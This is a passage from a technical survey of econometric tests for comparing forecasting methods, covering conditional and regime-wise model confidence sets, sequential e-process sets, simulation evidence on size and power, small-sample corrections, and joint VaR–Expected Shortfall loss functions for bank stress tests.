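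The forecaster builds a confidence set by running the test with each method in turn as the benchmark and keeping the methods that the test does not reject. In large samples, any method that is best at every $x$ stays in the 95 percent set with probability at least 95 percent. As with Kim and Ramdas's procedure, the guarantee applies to each best method separately. Li and colleagues argue that this limitation matters little, because two different methods are unlikely to have the same expected loss at every value of the state.

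### Why the set can be empty

A method that is best everywhere may not exist. In the earlier GARCH example, the normal method is better by 0.1 on calm days and the Student-t method by 0.4 on crisis days, so each fails in one regime. Suppose there are 400 calm days and 100 crisis days, the sample means equal the expected values, and the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.10. Applying the test to the two regimes gives:

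| Benchmark | Rival's loss minus benchmark's, calm | Rival's loss minus benchmark's, crisis | $k$ | Lowest bound $\hat\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.10 | −0.40 | 1.64 | −0.24 |
| Student-t | −0.10 | +0.40 | 1.95 | −0.002 |

Both bounds are negative, so the test rejects both methods and the set is empty. When the normal method is the benchmark, it is clearly ahead on calm days, so those days drop out of the calculation and $k$ is lower in the first row.

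The regime-wise sets from the same data are {normal} for calm days and {Student-t} for crisis days. Bauer and Kazak's sets cannot be empty, because some method always has the lowest expected loss within a regime and elimination stops when one method is left.

If some method were best in every state, a 95 percent set would be empty at most 5 percent of the time in large samples. An empty set is therefore evidence that the forecaster should switch methods as the state changes, but it does not identify which method to use in each state.

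This happened in the draft's application to US inflation, where Li and colleagues compared eight methods of forecasting one month ahead, from January 1990 to December 2015, under squared loss. Four were traditional: a random walk, a first-order autoregression, a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts several series jointly. The other four used machine learning. The lasso and the elastic net are regressions that shrink coefficients towards zero, bagging averages regressions fitted to resampled data, and the fourth is a regression on variables selected by a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

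On average, the tests could not separate the four machine-learning methods. Their mean squared errors were 65 to 69 percent of the random walk's. The conditional tests used seven state variables, one at a time. A method belongs to the 95 percent set if the test against all its rivals together does not reject it, so the draft's results imply these sets:

| State variable | Methods in the set |
|---|---|
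| Recent inflation | Elastic net, bagging, Bayesian vector autoregression |
| Growth in industrial production | None |
| Unemployment rate | Random forest, elastic net, lasso, Bayesian vector autoregression |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | None |
| Economic policy uncertainty | Random forest, elastic net, autoregression |
| Equity market volatility | Random forest, elastic net, lasso, bagging, Bayesian vector autoregression |
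| VIX | Random forest, elastic net, lasso |

The VIX is an index of expected share-price volatility derived from option prices. Two of the seven sets are empty. The fitted curves suggest that the set for macroeconomic uncertainty is empty because the lasso and the elastic net did worse than the random forest method when uncertainty was low and better when it was high.

Li and colleagues emphasize that the random forest method did well, since individual rivals beat it significantly in only 2 of 49 comparisons. Bagging lost 17 of its 49 comparisons, including five of the seven in which the state was macroeconomic uncertainty. But three of the seven sets exclude the random forest method, so it was not best in every state by the stricter joint test. The forecasts also used data as revised by 2016, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

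### One method for all conditions

When a method does pass, the forecaster can use it without observing the state, unlike a method chosen from a regime-wise set. She also does not have to decide where calm ends and crisis begins, or estimate a threshold as in the model of Odendahl and colleagues, which allows only one change in relative performance.

A badly placed cut-off could hide a change in which of two methods is more accurate, as the draft's results for Johnson & Johnson shares illustrate. A simple autoregression forecast the next day's variance less accurately than the HAR model when the VIX was below 30. It seemed more accurate when the VIX was above 30, though that advantage was not quite significant at the 5 percent level. A forecaster who defined a crisis as a VIX above 20 would have grouped days from both ranges together.

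She still has to choose the state variable, the range of states to test and the number of polynomial terms. The inflation sets show how much the choice of state variable matters. The estimates are least precise at extreme values, where there are few observations, so a method can remain in the set even if it does badly in crises. If only one method remains, it is probably the best in every state if any candidate is, but the result does not prove that such a method exists.

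The volatility application covered the S&P 500 and 27 large US stocks from 1997 to 2013. Each series had more than 3,000 daily forecasts, and the state was the previous day's VIX. HARQ, the HAR model that allows for measurement error, had the lowest average loss of the six methods, 0.185. ARFIMA, an autoregression with long memory, was next with 0.198. The table shows the number of series, out of 28, for which the test rejected HARQ as uniformly best.

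| Rival | 2020 draft | Published version | 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARFIMA | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| First-order autoregression | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 22-lag autoregression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22-lag autoregression with lasso | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| HAR | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The replication uses *forecastdom* (Cabrera, 2026), an R package for comparing forecasts. According to the package's guide, *Replicating Li et al. (2022)*, 23 of the 30 pairwise counts match the published ones and the others differ by at most two series. In the published results, HARQ was in the confidence set for 24 of the 28 series. For the S&P 500, the replication's 90 percent set contains only HARQ.

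The replication uses the original forecasts, so it checks the calculation but adds no new evidence about the methods. The published version has far fewer rejections than the draft, which suggests that the results are sensitive to how the test is carried out. For Johnson & Johnson, the draft did not reject HARQ against all its rivals together, but the replication did. The guide also prints p-values of 1 for several methods that the test rejects. This looks like a programming error, so those p-values are probably unreliable.

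The loss function may matter more. Both the draft and the replication use QLIKE with the forecast divided by the measured variance, the reverse of the ratio that Borup and Thyrsgaard used. A forecast of twice the measured variance has a loss of 0.31, and one of half the measured variance a loss of 0.19, so this loss function penalizes overestimates more. If the variance is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the best forecast under this loss is 1.5, although the expected variance is 2. A risk manager who worries more about underestimating risk could get a different ranking.

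*Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a Stata command that computes the same test and confidence set.

### Guarantees at every date

The guarantees for all the confidence sets so far apply to a single sample, whose length the forecaster chooses without looking at the results. A bank that recomputes its sets every month and acts when a method drops out has many chances to eliminate a method falsely. For example, if two methods are tied and a forecaster runs a 5 percent test after each of ten equal batches of data, she will reject equality at least once about 19 percent of the time.

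Let $\mathcal M^*_t$ be the set of best methods at date $t$. Arnold and colleagues require

$$P\bigl(\mathcal M^*_t\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M}_t\ \text{ for every date } t\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

An ordinary model confidence set guarantees this probability only at one date and only in large samples. The sequential guarantee holds in samples of any size, even if the forecaster stops the comparison because of what she has seen.

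The main tool is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "method $i$ is at least as good as method $j$". If the hypothesis is true, her expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when she stops, and by Ville's inequality the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=10$ percent, she can reject the hypothesis as soon as her wealth reaches 10.

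For loss differentials $d_t$ between $-c/2$ and $c/2$, one such process is

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_s d_s),\qquad 0\le\lambda_s\le 1/c,$$

where $d_t$ is method $i$'s loss minus method $j$'s. The gambler chooses the size of her bet, $\lambda_s$, before she sees the loss.

Suppose each differential is +0.5 or −0.5, so $c=1$, and she always bets $\lambda=0.5$. Her wealth rises by 25 percent when method $i$ does worse and falls by 25 percent when it does better. If the two outcomes are equally likely, she gains nothing on average. If method $i$ does worse 70 percent of the time, her wealth typically grows by about 7 percent per date and takes about 35 dates on average to reach 10. A one-sided 10 percent test at a date fixed in advance would have a 50 percent chance of rejecting after only about a dozen dates.

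With many methods, the gambler makes a separate bet for each rival against the hypothesis that method $i$ is at least as good as that rival, and the procedure averages the wealth from these bets. It then applies closed testing to these averages and drops a method if its adjusted value reaches $1/\alpha$. Averaging can make a method harder to drop. With 49 methods, if only one rival provides evidence against a method and the other bets lose nearly everything, the wealth from that one bet must reach about 480 to bring the average to 10.

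### Strong and weak notions of best

If relative performance changes over time, "best" can mean several things. Arnold and colleagues use three definitions, all based on expected losses given the information available before each outcome:

| Notion | A method is best if, compared with every rival, | Can there be no best method? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | its expected loss is no higher on any date | Yes |
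| Uniformly weak | its average expected loss up to each date is never higher | Yes |
| Weak | its average expected loss up to the current date is no higher | No |

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) had already developed e-processes for the weaker kind of hypothesis with two forecasters. The difference between the weaker and stronger kinds matters even when a forecaster's lapses are small. For example, a forecaster who is perfect six days a week and slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays is not strongly best, but she can be uniformly weakly best.

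A risk manager cannot tell from either kind of average which method suits today's regime. In the GARCH example, the normal method's accumulated expected advantage is 40 after 400 calm days. A crisis would have to last 100 days to cancel that advantage, and until then the normal method would be the only weakly best one. Under the strong notion, neither method is best once both regimes have occurred.

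The weak notion allows a method to return to the set. Arnold and colleagues used it to compare nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. At 55 stations, some methods that had dropped out came back towards the end of the period, after a major update to the weather model that supplied their inputs.

### The cost in power

Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters with different biases and errors in their estimates of uncertainty. After 1,000 dates, the 90 percent sets for the strong notion contained 8.41 methods on average, although only one was best. When the best forecaster did slightly worse on Sundays and they used the uniformly weak notion, the average was 9.95. In both cases, the best method stayed in the set throughout all 1,000 simulations, so the procedure was more cautious than 90 percent coverage requires.

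They also ran the ordinary model confidence set after every new date. Its sets were smaller, but they kept the best method only about 80 percent of the time. This shows the danger of repeating a procedure that was not meant for repeated use, but it does not contradict the procedure's guarantee for a fixed sample.

Dropping the correction for testing many methods recovers some of the lost power. The correction is unnecessary if the 90 percent coverage has to hold only for each best method separately, or if we know there is only one best method. Arnold and colleagues found that dropping it made the sets slightly smaller.

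The basic e-processes also require known bounds on the loss differentials, which squared loss does not have. Arnold and colleagues handle squared loss in a simulation by assuming normal errors with known variances, but a forecaster would rarely know these variances. In that simulation, an average of 4.06 of the nine methods remained in the confidence set.

The usual loss for quantile forecasts, such as a threshold that returns fall below on 1 percent of days, satisfies the requirement because the two forecasts limit how far their losses can differ, and both are known before the outcome. But the evidence accumulates very slowly. Suppose returns are independent and follow the Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance 1, and the normal method sets its threshold at −2.33 instead of the correct −2.61. With the default bet, half the maximum, the evidence against the normal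 method would take an average of about 8,500 trading days, or about 34 years, to reach 10. A one-sided 10 percent test at a fixed date would need about 3,500 days for an even chance of detecting the error.

### Running the sets regime by regime

Arnold and colleagues do not study separate regimes, but their e-process for the strong notion extends to them easily. The gambler may choose each bet using anything she knows before the outcome, including the regime, so she can bet only on dates when regime $l$ holds:

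$$E^{\,l}_t=\prod_{s\le t,\;S_s=l}(1+\lambda_s d_s).$$

Here $s$ is the date of the forecast, and the outcome arrives one period later. This process tests whether method $i$ is at least as good as method $j$ on every date in the regime, given everything the forecaster knows. For the weak notions, the forecaster can multiply each differential by the regime indicator and apply the existing procedure to the products. The resulting sets compare the methods' average expected losses over the regime's dates so far.

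This version would need no bootstrap, so gaps between crises and the choice of block length would not matter. The guarantee would also hold with any number of crisis dates. But with 100 crisis dates, the wealth would have to grow by about 2.3 percent per date to reach 10, and by 3.0 percent to reach the 20 needed for a 95 percent set. So a crisis set would probably stay large unless some methods were much worse than others.

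Overlapping forecasts create another difficulty. When a forecaster makes a new ten-day forecast every day, she has to place the next nine bets before she learns the outcome of the first. She could instead bet on just every tenth date, but then 100 consecutive crisis days would provide only ten bets.

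## What simulations show about size and power

In a simulation, the researcher sets the expected losses, so she knows which methods are best and can count a procedure's mistakes. Bauer and Kazak ran two simulations, both of which drew the losses directly from normal distributions, without fitting models or making forecasts.

### Ten methods whose ranking reverses

In the first experiment, every date belongs to one of two equally likely regimes. The expected losses of the ten methods are evenly spaced from $-\mu$ to $\mu$ in regime 1, and the order reverses in regime 2. The best and worst methods differ by $2\mu$ within each regime, but all ten have the same expected loss averaged across regimes. Each loss also contains independent noise with variance 1. Bauer and Kazak varied $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.5, used samples of 150, 500 and 1,000 dates, and repeated each setting 5,000 times, with a significance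 level of 5 percent.

The average set rarely dropped any method, which is correct because all ten tie for best on average. The regime-wise set shrank as $\mu$ and the sample size grew.

Bauer and Kazak show these results only as curves, but rough magnitudes can be calculated from the simulation design. With 150 dates, each regime has about 75. If $\mu=0.1$, the worst method's t-statistic is centred on 0.9, and the critical value for ten methods is about 2.57, so the procedure will usually keep all ten. With 1,000 dates and $\mu=0.5$, the worst method's statistic is centred on 11.8, so the procedure will almost always drop it. Even then, the expected losses of the best and second-best methods differ by only 0.11, and the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.063. A final test between these two would drop the second-best about 42 percent of the time, so the set would contain at least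 two methods in more than half of all samples.

Bauer and Kazak measure "power" by the average number of methods left in the set, as Hansen and colleagues did. A smaller number means more power. This average is a simple substitute for a rejection probability, since the elimination procedure runs several tests and ends with a set, which no single rejection probability can describe.

The count does not show which methods survived. A procedure that kept one method at random would always have a count of 1, the best possible result, but would exclude the best method nine times out of ten. The count is informative only alongside the share of samples in which the set contains the best method, which Bauer and Kazak do not report.

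### Two methods, separately and jointly

The second experiment compares two forecasting methods over 500 dates, with 10,000 repetitions. Bauer and Kazak use an ordinary t-test in each regime instead of the full elimination procedure. They compare this with the joint Wald test followed by the sign rule, which drops the method with the higher mean loss in the current regime.

In the simplest version, the methods differ in regime 1 and tie in regime 2. The table shows how often each test rejected equality, in percent.

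| Gap in regime 1 | Regimes equally likely: separate test, regime 1 | Separate test, regime 2 | Joint test | Regime 1 on 20% of dates: separate test, regime 1 | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 35.4 | 5.4 | 28.2 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 32.9 | 23.8 |
| 0.4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 79.7 | 51.7 | 39.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.6 | 5.4 | 94.5 | 70.1 | 56.8 |
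| 0.6 | 99.6 | 5.4 | 99.0 | 84.5 | 74.3 |

The separate test in regime 2 rejects about 5 percent of the time, as it should. The joint procedure wrongly drops a method in regime 2 whenever it rejects. When the regimes are equally likely, this happens in 10 percent of samples if the gap in regime 1 is 0.1, and in 99 percent if the gap is 0.6.

The separate test also detects the gap in regime 1 more often, especially when that regime is rare. At a gap of 0.4, it does so in 51.7 percent of samples, compared with 39.5 percent for the joint test.

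The comparison changes when the methods differ in both regimes. In the next table, method 1 is better in regime 1 and method 2 is better in regime 2. The last column gives the percentage of samples in which the joint procedure dropped the better method in regime 2.

| Share of dates in regime 1 | Gap, regime 1 | Gap, regime 2 | Separate test, regime 1 | Separate test, regime 2 | Joint test | Better method dropped in regime 2 |
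|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.03 | 99.7 | 5.9 | 99.2 | 39.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 88.2 | 35.1 | 89.1 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 49.8 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 32.9 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The joint procedure does well when both gaps are fairly large. With gaps of 0.4 and 0.2, it drops the worse method for regime 2 in about 85 percent of samples, compared with 35 percent for the separate test. It drops the better method in only 4 percent. A forecaster who wants a single method for each regime would prefer the joint procedure here.

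Part of this advantage comes from the sign rule, which applies in both regimes after one rejection. The joint test's lead is smaller when the aim is only to detect whether the methods differ in at least one regime. With gaps of 0.3 in both regimes, the joint test rejects in 86.4 percent of samples, while at least one of two separate tests at the 2.5 percent level would reject in about 80 percent.

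Bauer and Kazak count wrong eliminations only in regime 2, which is never the rarer regime, so their results omit the error that would worry a risk manager most, which is dropping the better method for a crisis. Suppose regime 1 is a crisis on 20 percent of dates and both gaps are 0.2. At the noise level that fits the published results, the crisis sample mean has the wrong sign in about 16 percent of samples, and the joint procedure would drop the better crisis method in about 6 percent. The published rate of wrong eliminations for the calm regime in the same setting is 0.2 percent.

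The tied regime is also always at least as long as the other, with about 250 or 400 dates, so the 5 percent rejection rates are weak evidence about the test's size in a short crisis.

### Checking the printed power

The power of a two-sided 5 percent test follows from the gap $\Delta$, the number of dates $n$ in the regime and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss differential:

$$P(\text{reject})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}-1.96\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}-1.96\right),$$

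where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Bauer and Kazak state that the two losses are independent with variance 1. Their difference then has variance 2, so $\sigma=\sqrt2$. With a gap of 0.1 and 250 dates, the ratio $\Delta\sqrt n/\sigma$ is 1.118 and the power is 20.1 percent. The published figure is 12.6 percent. With 10,000 repetitions, simulation error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

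A standard deviation of 2 fits all the results closely:

| Gap | Dates in regime | Power if $\sigma=\sqrt2$ | Power if $\sigma=2$ | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 20.1% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.2 | 250 | 60.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| 0.4 | 250 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 56.4% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 98.9% | 85.1% | 84.5% |

The program may have drawn each loss with variance 2 instead of 1, or it may have used only half the stated number of dates. Either would give the same power, so we can't tell from the published figures which happened.

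Because of the discrepancy, a reader has to divide the gaps by $\sqrt2$ to match the stated design, so the row for 0.4 describes a gap of about 0.28. Anyone who used the published figures to plan a sample would collect twice as many dates as the stated design requires. If the variance is the cause, the joint test's denominator is also inflated less than the stated design implies, by at most 4.5 percent instead of 9 percent when the regimes are equally likely.

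The main conclusions still hold. The rejection rate in a tied regime does not depend on the scale of the noise, and the comparison between the separate and joint tests is fair because both used the same simulated losses. It is unclear whether the first experiment has the same problem. If it does, the final test in its easiest setting would drop the second-best method about 24 percent of the time instead of 42 percent.

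### More methods, more means to estimate

Borup and Thyrsgaard simulated the joint test with up to ten methods, using a nominal level of 10 percent and 10,000 repetitions. The loss differentials were correlated with each other but not over time, and their variance was higher in the first half of the sample than in the second. The test functions were a constant and the previous value of every loss differential, so the number of means to test rises from 2 with two methods to 20 with five and 90 with ten.

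The table gives rejection rates, in percent, with 250 dates. In the power simulations, one method is worse than all the others by 0.25, about a quarter of a standard deviation of the loss differential.

| Methods | Size: uncorrected | Size: thresholding | Size: thresholding and extra term | Power: thresholding | Power: thresholding and extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 29.4 | 97.2 | 99.5 |
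| 3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 78.4 | 90.1 |
| 10 | not reported | 12.2 | 13.0 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

The uncorrected test rejects a true null 17.3 percent of the time with five methods, because it requires estimating a 20-by-20 covariance matrix from 250 dates. With 1,000 dates the rate falls to 11.3 percent. Thresholding, which sets small covariances to zero, largely corrects the size, but power still falls as the number of means grows. The extra term, which responds to any single large mean, recovers much of that power. With ten methods it raises power from 52.5 to 75.2 percent and barely changes the size, but with two methods it makes the test unreliable.

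Twenty methods and two regimes give 38 means, about as many as seven methods do in this design. With seven methods and 250 dates, the test with thresholding had a size of 8.2 percent and a power of 62.4 percent. With a rare crisis regime, the test would probably do worse.

Borup and Thyrsgaard also simulated two equally likely regimes in which one method's advantage in the first became a disadvantage in the second. With 500 dates and five or ten methods, the joint test's power rose quickly as the performance gap grew. The average test rejected close to 10 percent of the time, as it should when the methods tie on average.

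All these experiments simulate the losses directly. Giacomini and White instead compared actual forecasts of changes in US inflation, one from a rolling mean and the other from a first-order autoregression. To make the two equally good, they replaced the true outcome with the midpoint of the forecasts plus noise. With estimation windows of 36 to 360 months, their nominal 10 percent joint test had roughly the right size, though it tended to reject slightly too rarely. So estimating the forecasts did not visibly distort the test's size here, although the experiment has no regimes.

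### Conditions the experiments leave out

In Bauer and Kazak's simulations, losses are independent across methods and over time, regimes have no persistence, and the reported regime is always correct. The regime with the fewest dates has about 75. Real crises differ in all these respects, though not all of these differences do harm.

Gaps between methods are easier to detect when the methods' losses are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, a gap of 0.1 is as easy to detect as a gap of 0.45 between methods with independent losses.

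Reporting errors make a gap harder to detect. They halved the gap in the earlier example, and in Bauer and Kazak's results for the rare regime, halving a gap of 0.6 lowers the chance of detection from 84.5 to 32.9 percent.

Persistence alone makes the number of crisis dates in a sample hard to predict. Suppose crises make up 20 percent of dates. If each date's regime is drawn independently, a sample of 500 almost always contains between 80 and 120 crisis dates. If crises last 50 days on average and calm periods 200, the standard deviation of the number of crisis dates rises from 9 to about 76, and about one sample in 15 contains no crisis at all. Persistence is a bigger problem when losses within a crisis are also correlated.

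Bauer and Kazak also did not check whether the set keeps every best method when several tie in a regime. Other studies of confidence sets do report coverage, and the sequential sets of Arnold and colleagues had coverage above their nominal level. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) compares two ways of covering all the best methods at once. The simpler one divides the error rate by the number of methods, and a two-step version came much closer to the nominal coverage. Joint coverage can therefore be too high as well as too low, and excessive coverage usually means larger sets. We cannot infer from either result the coverage of a regime-wise set built from a short block-bootstrap sample.

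### What happens in short samples with dependent losses

Research on the Diebold-Mariano test is the best guide to what to expect, because a regime-wise set for two methods is essentially that test applied to the regime's dates. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, simulated 40 and 120 one-step-ahead forecasts with increasingly correlated errors. With 120 forecasts and an autocorrelation of 0.8, a nominal 5 percent test that ignored the autocorrelation rejected a true null 13 percent of the time, and the rate was higher with 40 forecasts. Allowing for correlation but keeping the normal critical value only partly corrected these excess rejections.

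The remaining problem is that the standard error is itself an estimate. When it happens to be too small, the t-statistic is too large, and the normal critical value makes no allowance for this. Fixed-smoothing methods do. One version weights the covariances in the same way as a bootstrap with blocks of $w$ dates, so that the weights decline to zero at a distance of $w$. With $b=w/n$, the two-sided 5 percent critical value is approximately

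$$1.96+2.97\,b+0.42\,b^2-0.53\,b^3.$$

With 100 crisis dates, the critical value is 2.11 for $w=5$, 2.26 for $w=10$ and 2.57 for $w=20$. With 400 calm dates and $w=10$, it is 2.03. In Coroneo and Iacone's simulations, tests with such critical values had the correct size at both sample lengths and every degree of autocorrelation, as did a test with block-bootstrap critical values.

That second result may not hold for Bauer and Kazak's bootstrap. Their algorithm divides by the same estimated standard error in every resample, so it does not account for how much that estimate varies. With two methods, the critical value is therefore close to 1.96 whatever the block length.

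Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, an R package for comparing forecasts, show how much this can matter. They used McCracken's design, which compares a forecast of zero with a rolling mean. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level reject a true null with 75 forecasts, averaged over four estimation windows.

| Standard error and critical value | One step ahead | Twelve steps ahead |
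|---|---|---|
| Equal weights up to the horizon, normal value | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Declining weights over 4 dates, normal value | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| Declining weights over 12 dates, normal value | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Declining weights over 12 dates, fixed-smoothing value | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| t-test on the means of five blocks | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The third row is the closest to a regime-wise set built with blocks of 12 dates. It suggests that with 75 crisis dates, a nominal 95 percent set could wrongly drop one of two tied methods about 10 percent of the time. Longer blocks do not fix this unless the critical value also rises. With 1,000 forecasts, the rate in the third row falls to about 5 percent.

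The higher critical value reduces power only slightly in these simulations. After adjusting every test to have a true size of 5 percent, Shin and Schor found that, for one-step forecasts, the test with long declining weights was at least as powerful as the test that used only the sample variance. The t-test on block means is less reliable. With 1,000 one-step forecasts and five blocks, its adjusted power was 57 percent, compared with 81 percent for the fixed-smoothing test. In a second design, it rejected a true null 9.6 percent of the time.

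The correction can change the conclusion drawn from real forecasts. Shin and Schor compared a survey's forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The standard test gave a statistic of 2.79 and rejected equal accuracy. With declining weights over nine quarters, the statistic was 2.26, below the fixed-smoothing critical value of about 2.64, so the corrected test did not reject. It rejected only when the weights covered three quarters or fewer. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, Coroneo and Iacone found a significant advantage for the survey even with the correction, so 40 quarters were probably too few to detect it.

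Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing tests also had the correct size with few observations when applied to forecasts of a whole distribution.

For a regime-wise set with only two methods, a forecaster can use the fixed-smoothing critical value directly. The formula does not apply to the largest of several t-statistics, so with more methods she could instead recompute the standard errors within each resample so that the bootstrap reflects their variability. Even then, 100 dates in blocks of ten provide only ten blocks' worth of information.

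### How many crisis dates are enough

For two methods, the power formula also gives the number of dates needed to detect a gap. An 80 percent chance of rejection requires the expected t-statistic to exceed the critical value by 0.84, so

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}.$$

The number of crisis dates required depends on the gap relative to the standard deviation of the loss differential. The table gives this number for three cases. The column for correlated losses uses the earlier example of ten-day crises, in which correlation multiplies the variance of the mean by 2.6. In the last column, the losses are independent, but reporting errors halve the gap.

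| Gap in standard deviations | Independent losses | Correlated losses | Reporting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 785 | 2,041 | 3,140 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 511 | 785 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 227 | 349 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 128 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 82 | 126 |

If crises make up 5 percent of trading days, a bank needs about 18 years to collect 227 crisis dates. With 100 crisis dates and correlated losses, it can expect to detect only gaps of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Under the fixed-smoothing correction, with a critical value of 2.26, the bank would need roughly a fifth more dates.

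The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter in practice, not the one observed in the sample. If the forecaster uses the observed gap, a test that only just rejects always has an estimated power of about 50 percent, so she learns nothing new from the calculation. She can still estimate the standard deviation from past losses.

With many methods, the power to eliminate a worse one also depends on how good the others are. With 100 crisis dates and independent losses with variance 1, a test of two methods whose expected losses differ by 0.4 rejects equality 81 percent of the time. If one method's expected loss is 0.4 higher than that of 19 tied rivals, the procedure with the maximum t-statistic drops it about 86 percent of the time, because the average loss of all 20 methods is a less noisy benchmark than the loss of a single rival.

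If one method is better by 0.4 than 19 tied rivals, each rival is only 0.02 worse than the group average, and the chance of dropping even one of them at the first step is about 9 percent. The range statistic, which compares methods in pairs, would reject in roughly three quarters of samples. It is therefore the better choice for a forecaster who hopes to find one outstanding method among many mediocre ones.

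These sample sizes will not be enough if they cover too few crises. Suppose one tenth of the differential's variance comes from a component shared by all dates in the same crisis, such as the cause of that crisis. With two crises, the smallest gap that a test could detect 80 percent of the time would be at least 0.63 standard deviations, however long the crises lasted and even if the forecaster knew the true variance. With ten crises, it would be at least 0.28.

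## An application to stress tests of Expected Shortfall

Bauer and Kazak used the regime-wise sets to choose methods for forecasting large losses on US shares. Banks must forecast such losses for periods of market stress, so the procedure seems well suited to the task. However, the regimes in the study are single years chosen after the event, which do not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

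Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a threshold that a position's losses should exceed only rarely. At the 97.5 percent level, they should exceed it on 2.5 percent of days. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss on those days.

For a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, the normal method from the earlier GARCH example gives a VaR of 3.9 percent and an ES of 4.7 percent. The Student-t method with five degrees of freedom gives 4.0 and 5.5 percent. The two methods give nearly the same threshold for the worst days, but the Student-t method gives a larger average loss on those days. ES reflects the severity of losses beyond VaR, which *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists as one of its advantages.

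ES also accounts for diversification more sensibly than VaR. Suppose each of two independent bonds has a 2 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The VaR of each bond is zero, because a loss occurs less than 2.5 percent of the time. But at least one defaults 3.96 percent of the time, so the VaR of holding both is 100. The ES of each bond is 80, and the ES of holding both is 101.6, which is less than the sum of their individual ES values, 160.

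### Why the two need a joint loss function

To compare methods, a forecaster needs a loss function whose expected value is lowest for the correct forecast. Such functions exist for VaR, but not for ES alone.

To see why, suppose there were one for ES. Position A always loses 10. Position B loses 20 with probability 1.25 percent and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an ES of 10, so in each case the expected loss would be lowest for a forecast of 10. Now let a coin toss decide which position the bank holds. The expected loss for any forecast is the average of its expected losses under A and B, so it would still be lowest at 10. But a quarter of the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes are now losses of 20 and the rest are losses of 10, so the true ES is 12.5.

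Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the problem disappears if the forecaster scores VaR and ES together. Let $x$ be the return, with losses negative, and let $v$ and $e$ be the forecasts of VaR and ES, also negative. With $\alpha=0.025$, one family of valid loss functions is

$$L=(\mathbf 1\{x\le v\}-\alpha)(v-x)+G(e)\Bigl[e-v+\tfrac1\alpha\mathbf 1\{x\le v\}(v-x)\Bigr]-\mathcal G(e),$$

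where $G$ is positive and increasing and is the derivative of $\mathcal G$. The first term scores the VaR forecast. If that forecast is correct, the expression in square brackets has mean $e-\mathrm{ES}$, so an error in $e$ adds

$$\mathcal G(\mathrm{ES})-\mathcal G(e)-G(e)(\mathrm{ES}-e)$$

to the expected loss. This is never negative, because $\mathcal G$ is convex.

Bauer and Kazak use the logistic function $G(e)=\exp(e)/(1+\exp(e))$, as does *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015). With this function, the units of returns affect how much errors in the ES forecast count. Suppose the true ES is 17 percent and a method forecasts 38 percent. If returns are in decimals, the error adds 0.0054 to the expected loss. If they are in percent, it adds only 0.00000004, because $G$ is practically zero at −17 and −38. In a severe crisis, a comparison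 in percent would therefore rank the methods almost entirely by their VaR forecasts.

Fissler and Ziegel leave the choice of functions open and show that the first term is optional. One way to avoid the problem is to drop that term and use $\mathcal G(e)=-\log(-e)$, which is valid if all ES forecasts are negative. Changing the units then adds the same constant to every method's loss, and the cost of an error in $e$ becomes

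$$\log\frac{e}{\mathrm{ES}}+\frac{\mathrm{ES}}{e}-1.$$

Forecasting 38 when the true value is 17 costs 0.25, while forecasting 17 when the true value is 38 costs 0.43.

### What the Basel rules require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation. Bauer and Kazak refer to its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), which is now part of the consolidated Basel Framework. Under the framework's *Internal models approach*, banks that use their own models must compute ES every day at the 97.5 percent level and calibrate it to a period of stress.

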